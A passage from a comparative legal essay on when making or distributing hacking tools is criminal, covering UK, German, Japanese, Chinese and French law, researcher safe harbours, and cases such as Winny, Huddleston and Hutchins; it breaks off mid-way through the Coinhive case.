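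*Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, notes that the Act does not define "likely". It says prosecutors should look at what the article does and how much thought, if any, the suspect gave to who would use it, for example whether the suspect circulated it to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" or posted it openly. It also says that the suspect must have held an actual belief and that suspicion is not enough.

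To judge how likely misuse was, prosecutors should consider:

- whether someone developed the article "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing a computer misuse offence;
- whether it is widely available commercially and sold through legitimate channels;
- whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes;
- whether it has a substantial installed base;
- how the context in which someone used it for the offence compares with its original purpose.

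Most of these questions concern the software rather than what the supplier knew or intended. They partly restore the object test that Parliament left out of section 3A, although the guidance uses both "primarily" and "sole", which are different standards, without specifying which applies. The last question assumes that someone has already committed an offence with the article, which the section does not require.

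When the first version of the UK guidelines appeared, critics objected that free, open-source tools are not sold commercially and that new products have not had time to gain many users, according to Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008). Nmap would do badly on the question of commercial sale but well on the questions of legitimate use and installed base. A week-old program that a researcher wrote to demonstrate a flaw would do badly on all three, even if the researcher was honest.

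According to a report carried by the Computer Crime Research Center, the early guidance also told prosecutors to make sure that a suspect had criminal intent if the program was dual-use. This protected suppliers more than the Act did, because the subsection requires only belief. However, the guidance set prosecution policy and did not change the offence. After the guidance was updated in 2020, the CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argued that only a change in the law would give researchers the comfort they need.

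The guidance does not settle whether misuse must be likely for each copy of a program or for the program as a whole. Suppose that one in every thousand people who download a password cracker misuses it, and that 10,000 people download it. The chance that any given copy will be used in a crime is 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one will be is above 99.99 percent, if the downloaders act independently. The programmer therefore does not believe misuse to be likely if "article" means the copy that each person receives. If it means the whole program, almost any popular security tool would meet the test. The questions about legitimate use and installed base make more sense if "article" means a single copy, since a large number of users would otherwise count against the supplier.

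### Foreseeing a crime and accepting it

Under German law, a person has conditional intent (Eventualvorsatz) if they foresee that a crime may result from what they do and accept that outcome. Section 202c punishes someone who "prepares" a computer crime by making or supplying a hacking tool, but does not say which form of intent this requires. The Bundesverfassungsgericht reported that legal commentators almost unanimously considered conditional intent enough, as it was for similarly worded offences such as preparing to counterfeit money. The court cited one dissenting scholar and applied the majority view without defending it at length.

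On that view, suppliers must have foreseen that someone might use the program for a crime, and accepted that use. German courts find acceptance even when a person dislikes a result but puts up with it for the sake of another goal. As a safeguard, the court required prosecutors to prove acceptance with concrete facts. Without them, the supplier may only have been careless, trusting that nothing would go wrong.

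The manager of the penetration-testing company lacked this intent, because the company planned to use malicious programs only on systems whose owners had agreed. The court warned that this would change if the company passed such programs to people it had no reason to trust. A supplier whose own aims are entirely lawful is still guilty if it recognises that recipients may use the program to commit crimes and accepts that possibility. Crime need not be the recipients' only use for the program.

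The court, following the Justice Ministry, also considered it natural to infer conditional intent when a person makes a program available to a group too large to keep track of, for example by posting it freely on the internet or sharing it in a forum with a suspect membership. Open distribution therefore counts against the supplier, as it does in the British guidance. The inference is not automatic, but to rebut it, a publisher would need to explain why they did not accept a risk they could hardly have overlooked.

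This warning applies only to software that meets the German object test, so it does not affect people who post nmap. That distinction protected the computer science professor, so the court expressly left open whether the professor had accepted the students' misuse. The professor arguably tolerated an unwelcome result to keep teaching, which is close to the definition of acceptance, but the professor's warnings to students could also show a refusal to accept it. Lecturers who publish real malware cannot rely on this case.

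### Winny and the author of a neutral program

Two years later, in *Case charged for accessoryship to violation of the Copyright Act* (2011), the Supreme Court of Japan considered the question that the German court had left open. The case concerned copyright rather than hacking, but the court based its ruling on the general accessory article of Japan's Penal Code, under which a person who helps an offender is liable.

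Isamu Kaneko wrote Winny, a program that let users exchange files without a central server and made it hard to identify the sender. He released the first trial version on his website in May 2002 and kept posting improved ones. In April 2003 he began a second series meant for a large bulletin-board system, but it could still share files in almost the same way. His website carried a warning not to exchange illegal files. In September 2003 one user downloaded Winny and made 25 video games available to the public without permission, and another did the same with two films. Prosecutors charged Kaneko with helping both users.

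Police arrested Kaneko, the creator of the file-sharing program Winny, in May 2004, and the Kyoto District Court convicted him in December 2006, according to TorrentFreak's *File-Sharing App Creator Not Guilty of Copyright Infringement*. The court held that the guilt of someone who provides a neutral technology depends on how people actually use it, what the provider knows about that use, and the provider's attitude. Kaneko knew that Winny was widely used for infringement and accepted this, so the court fined him 1.5 million yen.

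The Osaka High Court acquitted Kaneko in 2009 on a much narrower view of the law. The judges held that providers were liable only if they recommended using the software exclusively or mainly for illegal purposes, not if they merely accepted that someone among the public would probably misuse it. Kaneko had made no such recommendation.

The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal but rejected the High Court's rule. It saw no basis in the Penal Code for always requiring a recommendation, whatever the program was like and however people used it. But it also considered it reasonable to develop software by releasing unfinished versions free of charge and listening to users. To avoid an excessive chilling effect on developers, the court held that a general possibility of misuse could not make them accessories, even if they knew of it and accepted it and somebody then committed the crime. They are liable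 in only two situations:

- they perceive and accept a specific and immediate risk that someone will use the program for infringement, and that infringement happens;
- it is highly probable that a wide range of the people who obtain the program will use it for infringement, to an extent that one cannot tolerate as exceptional, and the developers perceive and accept this before an infringement happens.

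The first situation did not apply, because Kaneko knew nothing of the two users' plans. On the second, the court considered the nature of the program, its actual use and how he had distributed it. Winny made infringement hard to detect, anyone could download it, and about 40 percent of the files on the network appeared to be copyrighted works shared without permission. The court concluded that, viewed objectively, widespread infringement had been highly probable.

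Kaneko escaped conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he recognised and accepted misuse on that scale. He knew that a growing number of users infringed copyright. He had read magazine articles describing Winny as a safe way to avoid arrest, and had downloaded many apparently copyrighted files himself. But the majority thought that the articles did not reliably show how common infringement was, and that his own downloads gave him only a superficial view of it. The majority gave weight to his technical aims and his repeated warnings. It also noted that the second version made it easy to identify the internet addresses of people who opened discussion threads, which suggested that anonymity was not his only concern.

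Justice Takehiko Otani largely agreed with the legal test but would still have convicted Kaneko. He accepted that Kaneko could not have known the 40 percent figure, since no accurate survey existed at the time. But Kaneko had built the features that made infringement easy, offered them to everyone and read about the results. In Otani's view, Kaneko must have understood that infringement was no longer exceptional, and he accepted it by continuing to release the program. Otani also drew the opposite conclusion from the warnings. He agreed they showed that Kaneko did not want infringement, but inferred that Kaneko had posted them because he saw the risk. Kaneko still took no measures to prevent infringement.

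The dissent is persuasive about the warnings, since a developer can sincerely discourage something and still expect it to happen. Its statistical argument is weaker because Otani inferred the number of infringing users from the share of infringing files, and a few heavy users could account for many of those files. He also acknowledged that one survey dated from 2006 and that the estimate for 2003 had to be lower.

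The majority protected Kaneko partly because he lacked good information about how people used Winny. Awkwardly, this means that a developer who avoids finding out may be safer than one who commissions a survey. Otani also sympathised with Kaneko. He thought the authorities had acted too hastily, before any copyright owner had complained to Kaneko, and would have taken this into account in sentencing. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Denies Copyright Liability for File Sharing Software Developer* (2011) described the ruling as the first of its kind in defence of file-sharing software and its developers.

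### China's two routes to liability

Article 285(3) of China's criminal law treats suppliers differently depending on what they supply. In the English text in China Daily's *Amendment VII to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), the first part covers anyone who provides tools "specially used" for intruding into computer systems or illegally controlling them, and does not mention what the supplier knows about any recipient. The second part covers programs and tools of every kind, but only if the supplier knows that the recipient is committing such an intrusion.

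The penalties are the same under both parts. A supplier faces up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious, and three to seven years if they are extremely serious. The Supreme People's Court's *Interpretation Concerning Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases* (2011), issued jointly with the national prosecution authority, sets the thresholds. A case is serious if the supplier provides for five people and the tool or the crime concerns login details for financial services, or for twenty people in other cases. Illegal income of 5,000 yuan or economic harm of 10,000 yuan also makes the case serious. Five times any of these figures makes it extremely serious.

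The interpretation defines specialised tools largely by function. They include programs that can get past a system's security measures and then take data or control the system without authorisation. In doubtful cases, a provincial or higher authority responsible for computer security must examine the program, and the court decides from the findings and the facts of the case. A password scanner that administrators use could be hard to classify, because whether its use is authorised depends on who runs it. Classification matters because a program that anyone can download may reach twenty people within minutes.

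The supplier of an ordinary scanner is much safer, because the second part of the offence requires the supplier to know that a person is already committing an intrusion. Knowing that a few unidentified downloaders will probably offend does not fit that wording. China's legislature, like the American Supreme Court in the morphine case, required less evidence about the customer where the product itself is more suspicious, but the legislature wrote the distinction into the offence.

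### General expectations and particular crimes

Suppose someone emails the programmer with the password cracker to ask for help installing it, and mentions a plan to break into a former employer's accounts. The programmer sends a working copy. The table compares this with posting the program for everyone. It covers only the mental element, on the assumption that the program meets the law's object test, if there is one.

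| Rule | Expects that a few unknown downloaders will offend | Knows of one recipient's plan and supplies the program |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Article 6; UK section 3A(1) | Not enough | Enough only if the supplier intends the crime |
| US conspiracy and accessory cases | Not enough in the cases above | Unsettled; a stake or a serious crime makes guilt more likely |
| UK section 3A(2) | Depends on what must be "likely" | Enough if the supplier believes the plan is likely to go ahead |
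| Germany, section 202c | Probably enough if the supplier posts the program freely | Enough if the supplier accepts the crime |
| Japan, Winny test | Not enough while misuse remains exceptional | Enough if the supplier accepts the risk and the crime follows |
| China, specialised tools | No knowledge of recipients mentioned | No knowledge of recipients mentioned |
| China, other tools | Not enough | Enough if the recipient has begun the intrusion and the case is serious |

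A good reason to treat the email differently is that the programmer can refuse one dangerous customer and still serve everyone else, whereas the only sure way to keep the program from unknown offenders is to withhold it from all honest users too. Open Casebook's *People v. Lauria* points to the same difficulty for online marketplaces such as Facebook, whose operators know that some customers will trade in drugs or guns. If that knowledge were enough for guilt, almost any service open to the public would be at risk.

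The argument for going further is that harm does not depend on whether the supplier knows the offender. A program that helps a thousand anonymous thieves does more damage than one sold to a single known thief. In response to this concern, Japan's Winny test takes account of the proportion of users who offend, while German law limits the offence to software developed for crime. The Japanese approach can protect a very popular program that causes great harm in total, if most of its users are honest. It also leaves developers guessing at the limit, because the court found that 40 percent of files was too much but did not say what share would have been acceptable.

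The timing of the supplier's knowledge also matters. In *Rosemond*, the accomplice had to know about the gun while he still had a realistic chance to withdraw. Prosecutors charged Kaneko over versions he posted in September 2003, after he had had more than a year to see how people used the program. Someone who uploads a program once and hears about misuse a year later cannot take the copies back, but a developer who keeps posting improved versions decides again with each release, usually knowing more each time.

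## How are security researchers and teachers protected?

The rules on intent already protect many honest users of hacking tools, because a penetration tester or a lecturer seldom wants anyone to commit a crime. But police may search a researcher's home and take their computers long before a court decides what the researcher intended. Countries have therefore tried to protect legitimate work more directly. Some limit the offence, some excuse anyone with a legitimate reason, some offer a defence to people who follow certain rules, and some leave the matter to prosecutors. The choice affects how much a researcher has to show. Very few of these protections clearly cover someone who publishes a tool for everyone.

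### Limits in the offence itself

Article 6(2) of the Budapest Convention exempts people from the tool offence if they make, obtain, distribute or possess a tool for any purpose other than committing the treaty's computer crimes. The article gives authorised testing and protection only as examples, so it also covers a lecturer who gives students a password cracker to show them how quickly weak passwords fail.

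This kind of limit requires prosecutors to prove a criminal purpose, and the researcher does not have to prove anything. It is also broad, covering distribution as well as possession. However, it adds little, because the treaty's offence already requires criminal intent. The explanatory report says that the words "without right" in the offence already contained this limit.

The main weakness of the Article 6(2) exemption is that the treaty sets only the minimum that a country must criminalise. Britain's belief-based offence goes further and has no such exemption. A British researcher charged with that offence cannot use Article 6(2) as a defence, and could at most ask the court to read unclear words in line with the treaty. The matching safeguard in the UN convention has the same weakness.

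Authorisation can also be hard to get. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper for the German Informatics Society, that a product such as a car contains components from many manufacturers, and a tester may need permission from all of them. They mention an independent researcher in the EU who asked for permission to test products and received replies from 15 percent of those contacted. Only about 13 percent allowed an analysis without restrictive conditions.

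### France's "legitimate reason"

Article 323-3-1 of the French penal code punishes anyone who imports, possesses, offers or supplies a program designed or specially adapted for computer crimes "without legitimate reason". Parliament created the offence in 2004 and in 2013 added research and computer security as examples of a legitimate reason.

Under this wording, a person with no criminal aim can still be guilty if their reason is not good enough. Someone who collects banking trojans out of curiosity may have no wish to rob anyone, but a court could decide that curiosity is not a legitimate reason.

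In principle, prosecutors must prove every part of an offence. But it is difficult to prove that a person has no good reason, so in practice the accused will usually have to offer one. A university lecturer can produce a course outline, and a penetration tester can produce a contract. An amateur may have nothing similar to show, although the article does not require professional status.

The clause applies to supply as well as possession, so a good reason could in theory justify publishing a tool. In October 2009, however, France's highest criminal court upheld the conviction of a security consultant who had posted material for exploiting security flaws on a public website. The judges did not accept the wish to inform the public as a legitimate reason, because the consultant, as an expert, knew that some readers might use the material for hacking. This reasoning is harsh, since almost any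 competent researcher knows the same thing. A defendant today could point to the words added in 2013, but these do not specify whether research includes publishing a tool for strangers.

### Safe harbours for people who report flaws

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet set conditions. According to Petersen and colleagues, seven European states expressly allow ethical hacking, which means breaking into systems to make them safer, and two more waive prosecution in certain circumstances.

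In Belgium, researchers must report a flaw promptly to the national cybersecurity centre, must not intend any harm and must do only what is necessary and proportionate. They also may not publish details of the flaw without the centre's consent. Portugal's rule, adopted in December 2025, requires good intentions, no financial motive, no damage and a prompt report.

Suppose a researcher notices that a hospital's booking site seems to expose patient records. Under rules like these, the researcher could open one record to confirm the flaw and report it the same day. A researcher who downloaded every record to make the report more impressive would lose the protection, because confirming the flaw didn't require it.

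Under fixed conditions, researchers can know in advance what they may do, which is harder under a vague phrase like "legitimate reason". But they have to be able to show that they complied, whatever the formal rules of proof are, so they will want to keep logs of what they did and dated copies of their reports.

Teachers gain little from these rules. A lecturer who gives students a twenty-year-old computer worm to take apart has no new flaw to report, and neither does a programmer who maintains a password cracker.

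Poland is an exception. Its law exempts people who act solely to secure computer systems, and Petersen and colleagues consider it the most liberal of the approaches they compare. The exemption is part of the country's tool offence, Article 269b of the criminal code, so it protects people who make or share programs as well as those who test systems. It also applies without a report. The word "solely" is a problem, because a researcher may publish a tool partly to help defenders and partly to build a reputation.

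### Britain's promised defence

British campaigners want a statutory defence to the Computer Misuse Act, under which a court would acquit a researcher whose conduct otherwise met the definition of an offence. Defendants normally have to produce some evidence to raise a defence. Parliament can then require them to prove it or require the prosecution to disprove it, and a researcher's risk depends a good deal on that choice.

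In the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out its plans for new laws, the government promised to update the Computer Misuse Act. The reform is to be part of a National Security Bill. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the government's aim to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". The CyberUp Campaign calls the commitment a turning point in *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, but says the test is whether the bill contains a clear and workable defence for good-faith work.

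The changes were still proposals in July 2026, when Poireault (2026) reported on another part of the package, cybercrime risk orders, in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*. These orders would let the authorities restrict what suspected hackers may do, even before there is enough evidence to prosecute them. A senior officer at the National Crime Agency expected them in late 2027 or early 2028.

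It is uncertain whether a new defence would apply to tools. In a parliamentary debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), the opposition's Ben Spencer proposed that ministers review the need for a research defence to section 1 of the Act, which concerns unauthorised access. A defence limited to that section would not help a person charged under section 3A with supplying a tool. The CyberUp Campaign wants protection for good-faith security activity in general, including research into flaws and attackers' methods. Parliament could extend that protection to tools.

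### Leaving it to prosecutors

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, against people doing good-faith security research. The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Researchers must try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owners does not qualify.

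This policy should spare an honest researcher a trial, but the researcher must convince a prosecutor rather than a judge and cannot enforce the policy in court. The department can also withdraw it without asking Congress. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing a researcher under the same Act.

The policy's definition covers accessing a computer but not publishing a tool. American copyright law has a similar gap. The Librarian of Congress can exempt security researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks, but cannot exempt people who supply the tools for it. But the statute has a separate exception for tools made solely for security testing that the computer's owner has authorised.

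British researchers also depend on prosecutors' discretion while they wait for a defence in law. In 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service listed factors for deciding whether a computer misuse case is in the public interest, including the damage to the victim and any steps the suspect took to hide their identity. The CyberUp Campaign noted that a group of legal experts had recommended that prosecutors also consider motive, such as whether the suspect wanted to reveal a security flaw. The factor about hidden identity could count against honest researchers, because some report flaws anonymously for fear of prosecution.

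One researcher told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that after accessing a criminal's network during an investigation, they raised their worries about prosecution with a senior police officer. The officer said prosecutors would consider the public interest even without a statutory defence. That may well be true, but the officer does not decide whom to prosecute, and a company could hardly rely on the remark when planning its work.

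### Germany's unfinished reform

Germany came close to adopting a safe harbour in 2024. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches*, a draft by the federal justice ministry, concerned section 202a of the criminal code, which punishes people who get past a security barrier to reach data without authorisation. Under the draft, access would not have been unauthorised if a person met two conditions:

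- they intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone responsible for the system, the manufacturer or the federal agency for information security;
- the access was necessary to find the flaw.

The exemption covered amateurs and companies as well as academics, and researchers did not need any prior sign that a flaw existed. But they had to plan to report the flaw to someone who could fix it or have it fixed. The ministry said that planning to publish it on their own website was not enough.

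The draft did not change section 202c, the tool offence. The ministry reasoned that once research was no longer a crime under section 202a, a program written for research would have no criminal purpose. A researcher could also obtain a program that criminals had written, because using it for permitted research would not be preparing a crime.

This reasoning works for researchers who obtain tools for themselves, but is less reassuring for those who share them. Someone who posts a criminal's program online cannot know that everyone who downloads it will use it for research, and courts could still have inferred conditional intent from posting it openly. The draft also made no exception for computer sabotage, because the ministry thought that deliberately causing such serious disruption should remain a crime even when the aim was to improve security.

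The Chaos Computer Club wanted parliament to abolish section 202c. According to heise online's *CCC*, the association welcomed the idea that testing supposedly secure systems is legal in principle, but objected that the draft expressly allowed only "obviously harmless inspections". It thought professional researchers would still work largely in "a dangerous gray area". Lilith Wittmann, a researcher who got into legal trouble after reporting a flaw in a political party's app, doubted that researchers could easily prove good intentions. She saw little real improvement if those intentions emerged only in court, after a house search.

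The law professor Kipker, in *The new cybercriminal law*, viewed the draft more favourably. Existing law treats research without permission as an offence that a court may later excuse, whereas under the draft it would not have been an offence at all. Kipker agreed with the ministry's reasoning on section 202c but thought a clarification would help because people were already misunderstanding it. Kipker's view on proof was close to Wittmann's. The ministry expected courts to judge intentions by outward facts, so researchers would have to document what they were doing and why.

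The draft never became law. Germany's current governing coalition has promised "legal certainty for IT security research", but heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reported that the justice ministry could not give a timetable. In August 2026, *Raus aus der Grauzone* (Rudl, 2026) still called the promise a vague declaration of intent.

Petersen and colleagues published their white paper that same month to advance the reform. They want unauthorised access to be prosecuted only if the person intended to cause harm, so that researchers no longer have to prove their good faith. They also want parliament to amend or abolish section 202c and punish people for using a tool to commit a forbidden act instead of for producing or distributing it. They argue that the ban mainly hinders well-meaning researchers, because criminals have the tools anyway.

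### From possessing an exploit to posting it

Suppose a researcher buys a common home router, finds a flaw in it and writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the device. The researcher tries it only on that router and keeps it on a private computer. This carries little or no legal risk under any of the laws above. The researcher has no criminal purpose, and a French court would probably accept research as a legitimate reason. The researcher also has little need of a safe harbour, having not entered anyone else's system.

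The researcher then posts the exploit on a public website before the manufacturer has fixed the flaw. The purpose may still be honest, such as warning owners and putting pressure on the manufacturer. Article 6(2) would still protect the researcher, as long as national law follows it. But anyone can now use the exploit to break into thousands of routers, and national protections become much less certain.

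In Britain, the researcher may be guilty if they believe someone is likely to use the exploit to commit an offence. They have no research defence, and under the prosecutors' guidance, posting the exploit openly would count against them. In France, the 2009 ruling is a serious obstacle for the researcher. A Belgian researcher who posts the exploit without the cybersecurity centre's consent loses the safe harbour and must rely on the ordinary limits of the tool offence. The Polish exemption could still apply if the researcher's only aim is to make systems safer.

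The American policy does not protect the researcher for posting the router exploit, but the researcher may not need that protection, because no general federal offence for hacking tools covers such an exploit. The remaining risk is liability under the rules on helping criminals, but a general expectation of misuse has not been enough to establish it.

German law may be safer for the researcher here than French or British law. The researcher wrote the exploit to demonstrate a flaw, so if nothing about its design or advertising suggests a criminal purpose, it is not a hacking tool under section 202c, even when strangers download it. The result changes if the researcher found the exploit on a criminal forum and posted a copy. That program was probably written for crime, and posting it publicly suggests the researcher accepted its criminal use.

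There is a reasonable argument for treating publication more strictly than possession. A private report gives the manufacturer time to fix the flaw, while a public exploit reaches criminals at the same time as everyone else. Even Petersen and colleagues, who want to legalise the distribution of tools, regard publicising an unfixed flaw as a last resort if the manufacturer does nothing. They say the warning should leave out technical details, and mention 45 to 90 days as the usual time for fixing software.

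That argument weakens once a fix is available. Administrators can then use the exploit to check whether their own routers are still vulnerable, and lecturers can teach with it, though criminals can still use it against owners who have not installed the fix. A law could protect people who publish after a fix or after a reasonable wait, but the Belgian and Portuguese safe harbours and the German draft deal mainly with how a researcher finds and reports a flaw.

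## Whom have prosecutors charged?

Most defendants in the best-documented cases sold software to people who wanted to get into someone else's computer or phone, and most pleaded guilty. They have little in common with a researcher who posts a router exploit to warn the router's owners. The fullest records come from the United States, which has no general offence covering hacking tools. Prosecutors there have relied instead on accessory liability, conspiracy and the wiretap law, and some defendants have disputed whether those laws cover selling software. Developers who gave their software away appear much less often, and prosecutors have had more trouble convicting them.

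### Taylor Huddleston's remote-administration program

A remote-administration program lets someone operate a computer from another place. A company's support staff might use one to repair an employee's laptop. An intruder who installs one secretly can read the owner's files, collect passwords and watch through the camera.

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer from Hot Springs, Arkansas, wrote and sold a program of this kind called NanoCore. He also sold Net Seal, which other developers used to prevent piracy of their software. When prosecutors charged him, he said that NanoCore was a benign program for administering computers, according to KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site. The journalist Kevin Poulsen thought the case raised a new question about when a programmer is responsible for what users do. KrebsOnSecurity doubted that the case would meaningfully test that question, given the government's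 evidence and the public posts by Huddleston and his alleged accomplices.

Huddleston's case did not test the question, because he pleaded guilty in July 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017) gives the agreed facts. Customers had used NanoCore to infect, or try to infect, tens of thousands of computers. Huddleston had also used Net Seal to help Zachary Shames distribute malware to 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers. Huddleston admitted that he intended his products to be used maliciously. He faced up to ten years in prison. In February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018).

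Because Huddleston admitted intent, no court had to decide what else could have proved it. The number of infections shows what his customers did, but a seller of legitimate support software may also have thieves among its customers. His arrangement with Shames is stronger evidence of intent. Managing licences is an innocuous service, but Huddleston was paid to do it for an identified distributor of malware. Similarly, the drug company in *Direct Sales* kept supplying a doctor whose orders made no medical sense.

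Other developers of remote-access programs have faced similar charges. In 2018, a 21-year-old from Kentucky pleaded guilty to writing and distributing LuminosityLink, which KrebsOnSecurity reported thousands of customers had used to enter tens of thousands of computers in 78 countries. In 2019, Canadian authorities charged the Toronto developer of Orcus, a program that sellers had marketed on underground forums. An administrator could have used any of these programs legitimately. The evidence against their developers came largely from the customers the programs attracted and the places where people advertised them.

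### The charges against Marcus Hutchins

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in May 2017 for finding the switch that stopped WannaCry, a destructive program spreading around the world. On 2 August, FBI agents arrested him in Las Vegas on unrelated charges. Prosecutors accused him of writing Kronos, a banking trojan, some years earlier and of conspiring with another person to sell it.

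According to *MalwareTech’s FBI-Induced Tour to Milwaukee, WI*, a post on the journalist Marcy Wheeler's blog emptywheel, the first indictment attributed only two acts to Hutchins, both programming: creating Kronos and helping to update it in February 2015. It attributed the other acts to his co-defendant, who was still at large. These included a sale in June 2015 for about $2,000 in digital currency, which four of the six charges cited.

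Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime, questioned the charges against Hutchins. He said prosecutors usually go after people who commit crimes with malware, and seldom those who have only written or sold it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally damage a computer by sending code to it. Kerr argued that selling the code is a different act, and that software by itself is not an interception device under the wiretap law. Hutchins's lawyers made the same two arguments at length, according to Wheeler's *After Reiterating Orin Kerr’s Arguments, MalwareTech Asks for the Indictment to Be* (emptywheel, 2018). They also demanded that prosecutors identify the ten computers that Hutchins had supposedly conspired to damage.

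Wheeler thought that courts had convicted malware sellers before, but only after their customers were caught doing damage. At that point, the only customer in the Hutchins case was an FBI agent, whom nobody accused of using Kronos against anyone. In Huddleston's case, by contrast, prosecutors could point to thousands of infected machines. Criminals had used Kronos in other countries, including Britain, but the American prosecutors had not based their charges on those attacks.

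In June 2018 prosecutors replaced the indictment with a more detailed one containing ten charges. They now alleged that Hutchins had also written an earlier piece of malware, UPAS Kit, and sold it in 2012 to a partner, who sold it to someone in Wisconsin. They said Hutchins had then given the partner Kronos to sell, used a YouTube video to show how it worked and referred potential customers to the partner. They also alleged that he had given the updated version to a person in California who was known to be involved in cybercrime, and charged him with lying to the FBI about whether his code was part of Kronos. If true, these allegations made Hutchins a business partner in selling malware, which is considerably worse than writing code that someone else sold.

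### The ruling on software, damage and intent

Hutchins asked the federal court in Milwaukee to dismiss the charges. Judge Joseph Stadtmueller refused in early 2019, largely adopting a magistrate judge's recommendation.

On the wiretap charges, the defence relied on an earlier decision that software cannot intercept anything until someone installs it on a device such as a computer. Stadtmueller found this logic faulty because a computer also cannot intercept anything without suitable software. He noted that most courts to consider the issue had accepted, or at least entertained, the idea that software can be a device. He added that the word "mechanism" in the statute seemed to include software, since a mechanism can be a process or technique for achieving a result.

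This reasoning has weak points. The statute's phrase is "electronic, mechanical, or other device", and "mechanical" is narrower than "mechanism". The defence had also pointed out that several of the earlier cases concerned software already running on a computer, where the courts did not need to distinguish the software from the computer. Hutchins's charges concerned software sold without a computer. The judge's answer still makes practical sense, because otherwise someone could sell a program for secret recording as a download and avoid a law that would apply if the same program came on a phone.

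Stadtmueller also rejected the argument that Kronos did no "damage", which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. The defence argued that copying data and sending it away leaves the original intact. The judge replied that stealing sensitive data impairs its integrity, and that prosecutors had in any case described the programs as code intended to damage computers. The first point stretches the definition a good deal, because an appeals court had already held that mere access is not damage, and a stolen password file still contains the same passwords.

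Hutchins argued that prosecutors had not alleged that he wanted any particular result. The judge held that at the indictment stage they only had to allege intent, which they had done by listing the elements of each crime. They would have to prove it at trial. He did not decide whether selling a banking trojan is enough to show that the seller intends what the buyer does with it.

Prosecutors had brought two charges over the same kind of advertising, and Stadtmueller held that they were separate crimes. One depended on whether Hutchins knew, or had reason to know, that the program's design made it mainly useful for secret interception. The other depended on whether the advertisement promoted that use, whatever the program's design. The wording of an advertisement could therefore make someone liable even if the program would otherwise be lawful to sell.

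Hutchins pleaded guilty in April 2019 to two of the ten charges. One was conspiracy, and KrebsOnSecurity (2019) describes the other as making, selling or advertising illegal wiretapping devices. Each carried up to five years in prison. Prosecutors dropped the other eight charges, the Associated Press (2019) reported. On 26 July Judge Stadtmueller sentenced Hutchins to time served and a year of supervised release. The judge said that stopping WannaCry mattered far more than the two pieces of malware Hutchins had admitted writing.

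Because Hutchins pleaded guilty, no jury weighed his intent and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on devices. Tor Ekeland, a lawyer who defends people in hacking cases, told the blogger Dissent that the plea might be good for Hutchins but not for computer law (*Marcus Hutchins' plea leaves unsettled whether writing certain types of code is illegal*, 2019). Many large companies use penetration-testing and keystroke-recording software, and Ekeland could not see how Kronos differed legally from lawful programs with similar functions.

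Ekeland is right that the functions overlap, but prosecutors also alleged that an updated copy went to a known cybercriminal, which is not something a company selling keystroke recorders to employers usually does. The worry is better founded for the wiretap charges, because the wiretap law can punish a sale or an advertisement without proof that any buyer later committed a crime. Whether a maker of monitoring software is liable then depends heavily on how a court understands the software's design and marketing.

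### Sellers of spyware for suspicious partners

The wiretap law has been easier to apply to companies that sell spyware to the public. Hammad Akbar was the chief executive of a company that sold StealthGenie, a phone app that secretly passed on the owner's calls and messages. The company's business plan listed people who suspected a spouse or partner of cheating among its target customers. Akbar pleaded guilty in November 2014 to selling and advertising an interception device. A federal judge in Virginia sentenced him to time served and fined him $500,000.

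Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, sold a similar product for monitoring other people's computers and phones. He pleaded guilty in January 2026, more than eleven years after Akbar did. In April the court sentenced him to time served and a $5,000 fine.

Monitoring software can have lawful users, such as a parent of a young child or an employer whose staff know about it. Advertising it to jealous partners largely removes doubt about the seller's intent, because those customers want to monitor someone secretly. Prosecutors also don't have to trace the harm from each sale. In this respect the wiretap law works like a tool offence, although it covers only interception.

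Akbar and Fleming received much lighter sentences than Huddleston, who had admitted helping with actual intrusions. Akbar's fine was a hundred times Fleming's, so neither sentence is a reliable guide to the usual penalty.

### A British attack service and a Japanese mining script

British prosecutors charged Adam Mudd both under section 3A and for carrying out attacks. As a teenager, Mudd wrote Titanium Stresser, a service that flooded websites with traffic until they stopped working. Customers paid to use it, and it carried out more than 1.7 million attacks. Mudd also launched hundreds of attacks himself. He pleaded guilty to supplying an article for use in computer misuse offences, carrying out attacks and concealing the proceeds. In April 2017 the Old Bailey sentenced him to two years' detention, which the Court of Appeal later reduced to 21 months.

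A person who runs an attack service and also uses it can hardly claim to be an indifferent supplier, so the case gives little guidance on the belief-based offence in section 3A, the part that worries security professionals.

The conduct in Japan's Coinhive case was much less obviously criminal. Coinhive was a script that website owners could add to their pages. It used part of the processing power of each visitor's computer to generate cryptocurrency, and the owner received a share. A web designer tried it on his music site in 2017 without telling visitors. Prosecutors charged him with keeping a program that gives computers improper commands, an offence Japan had introduced to deal with viruses.

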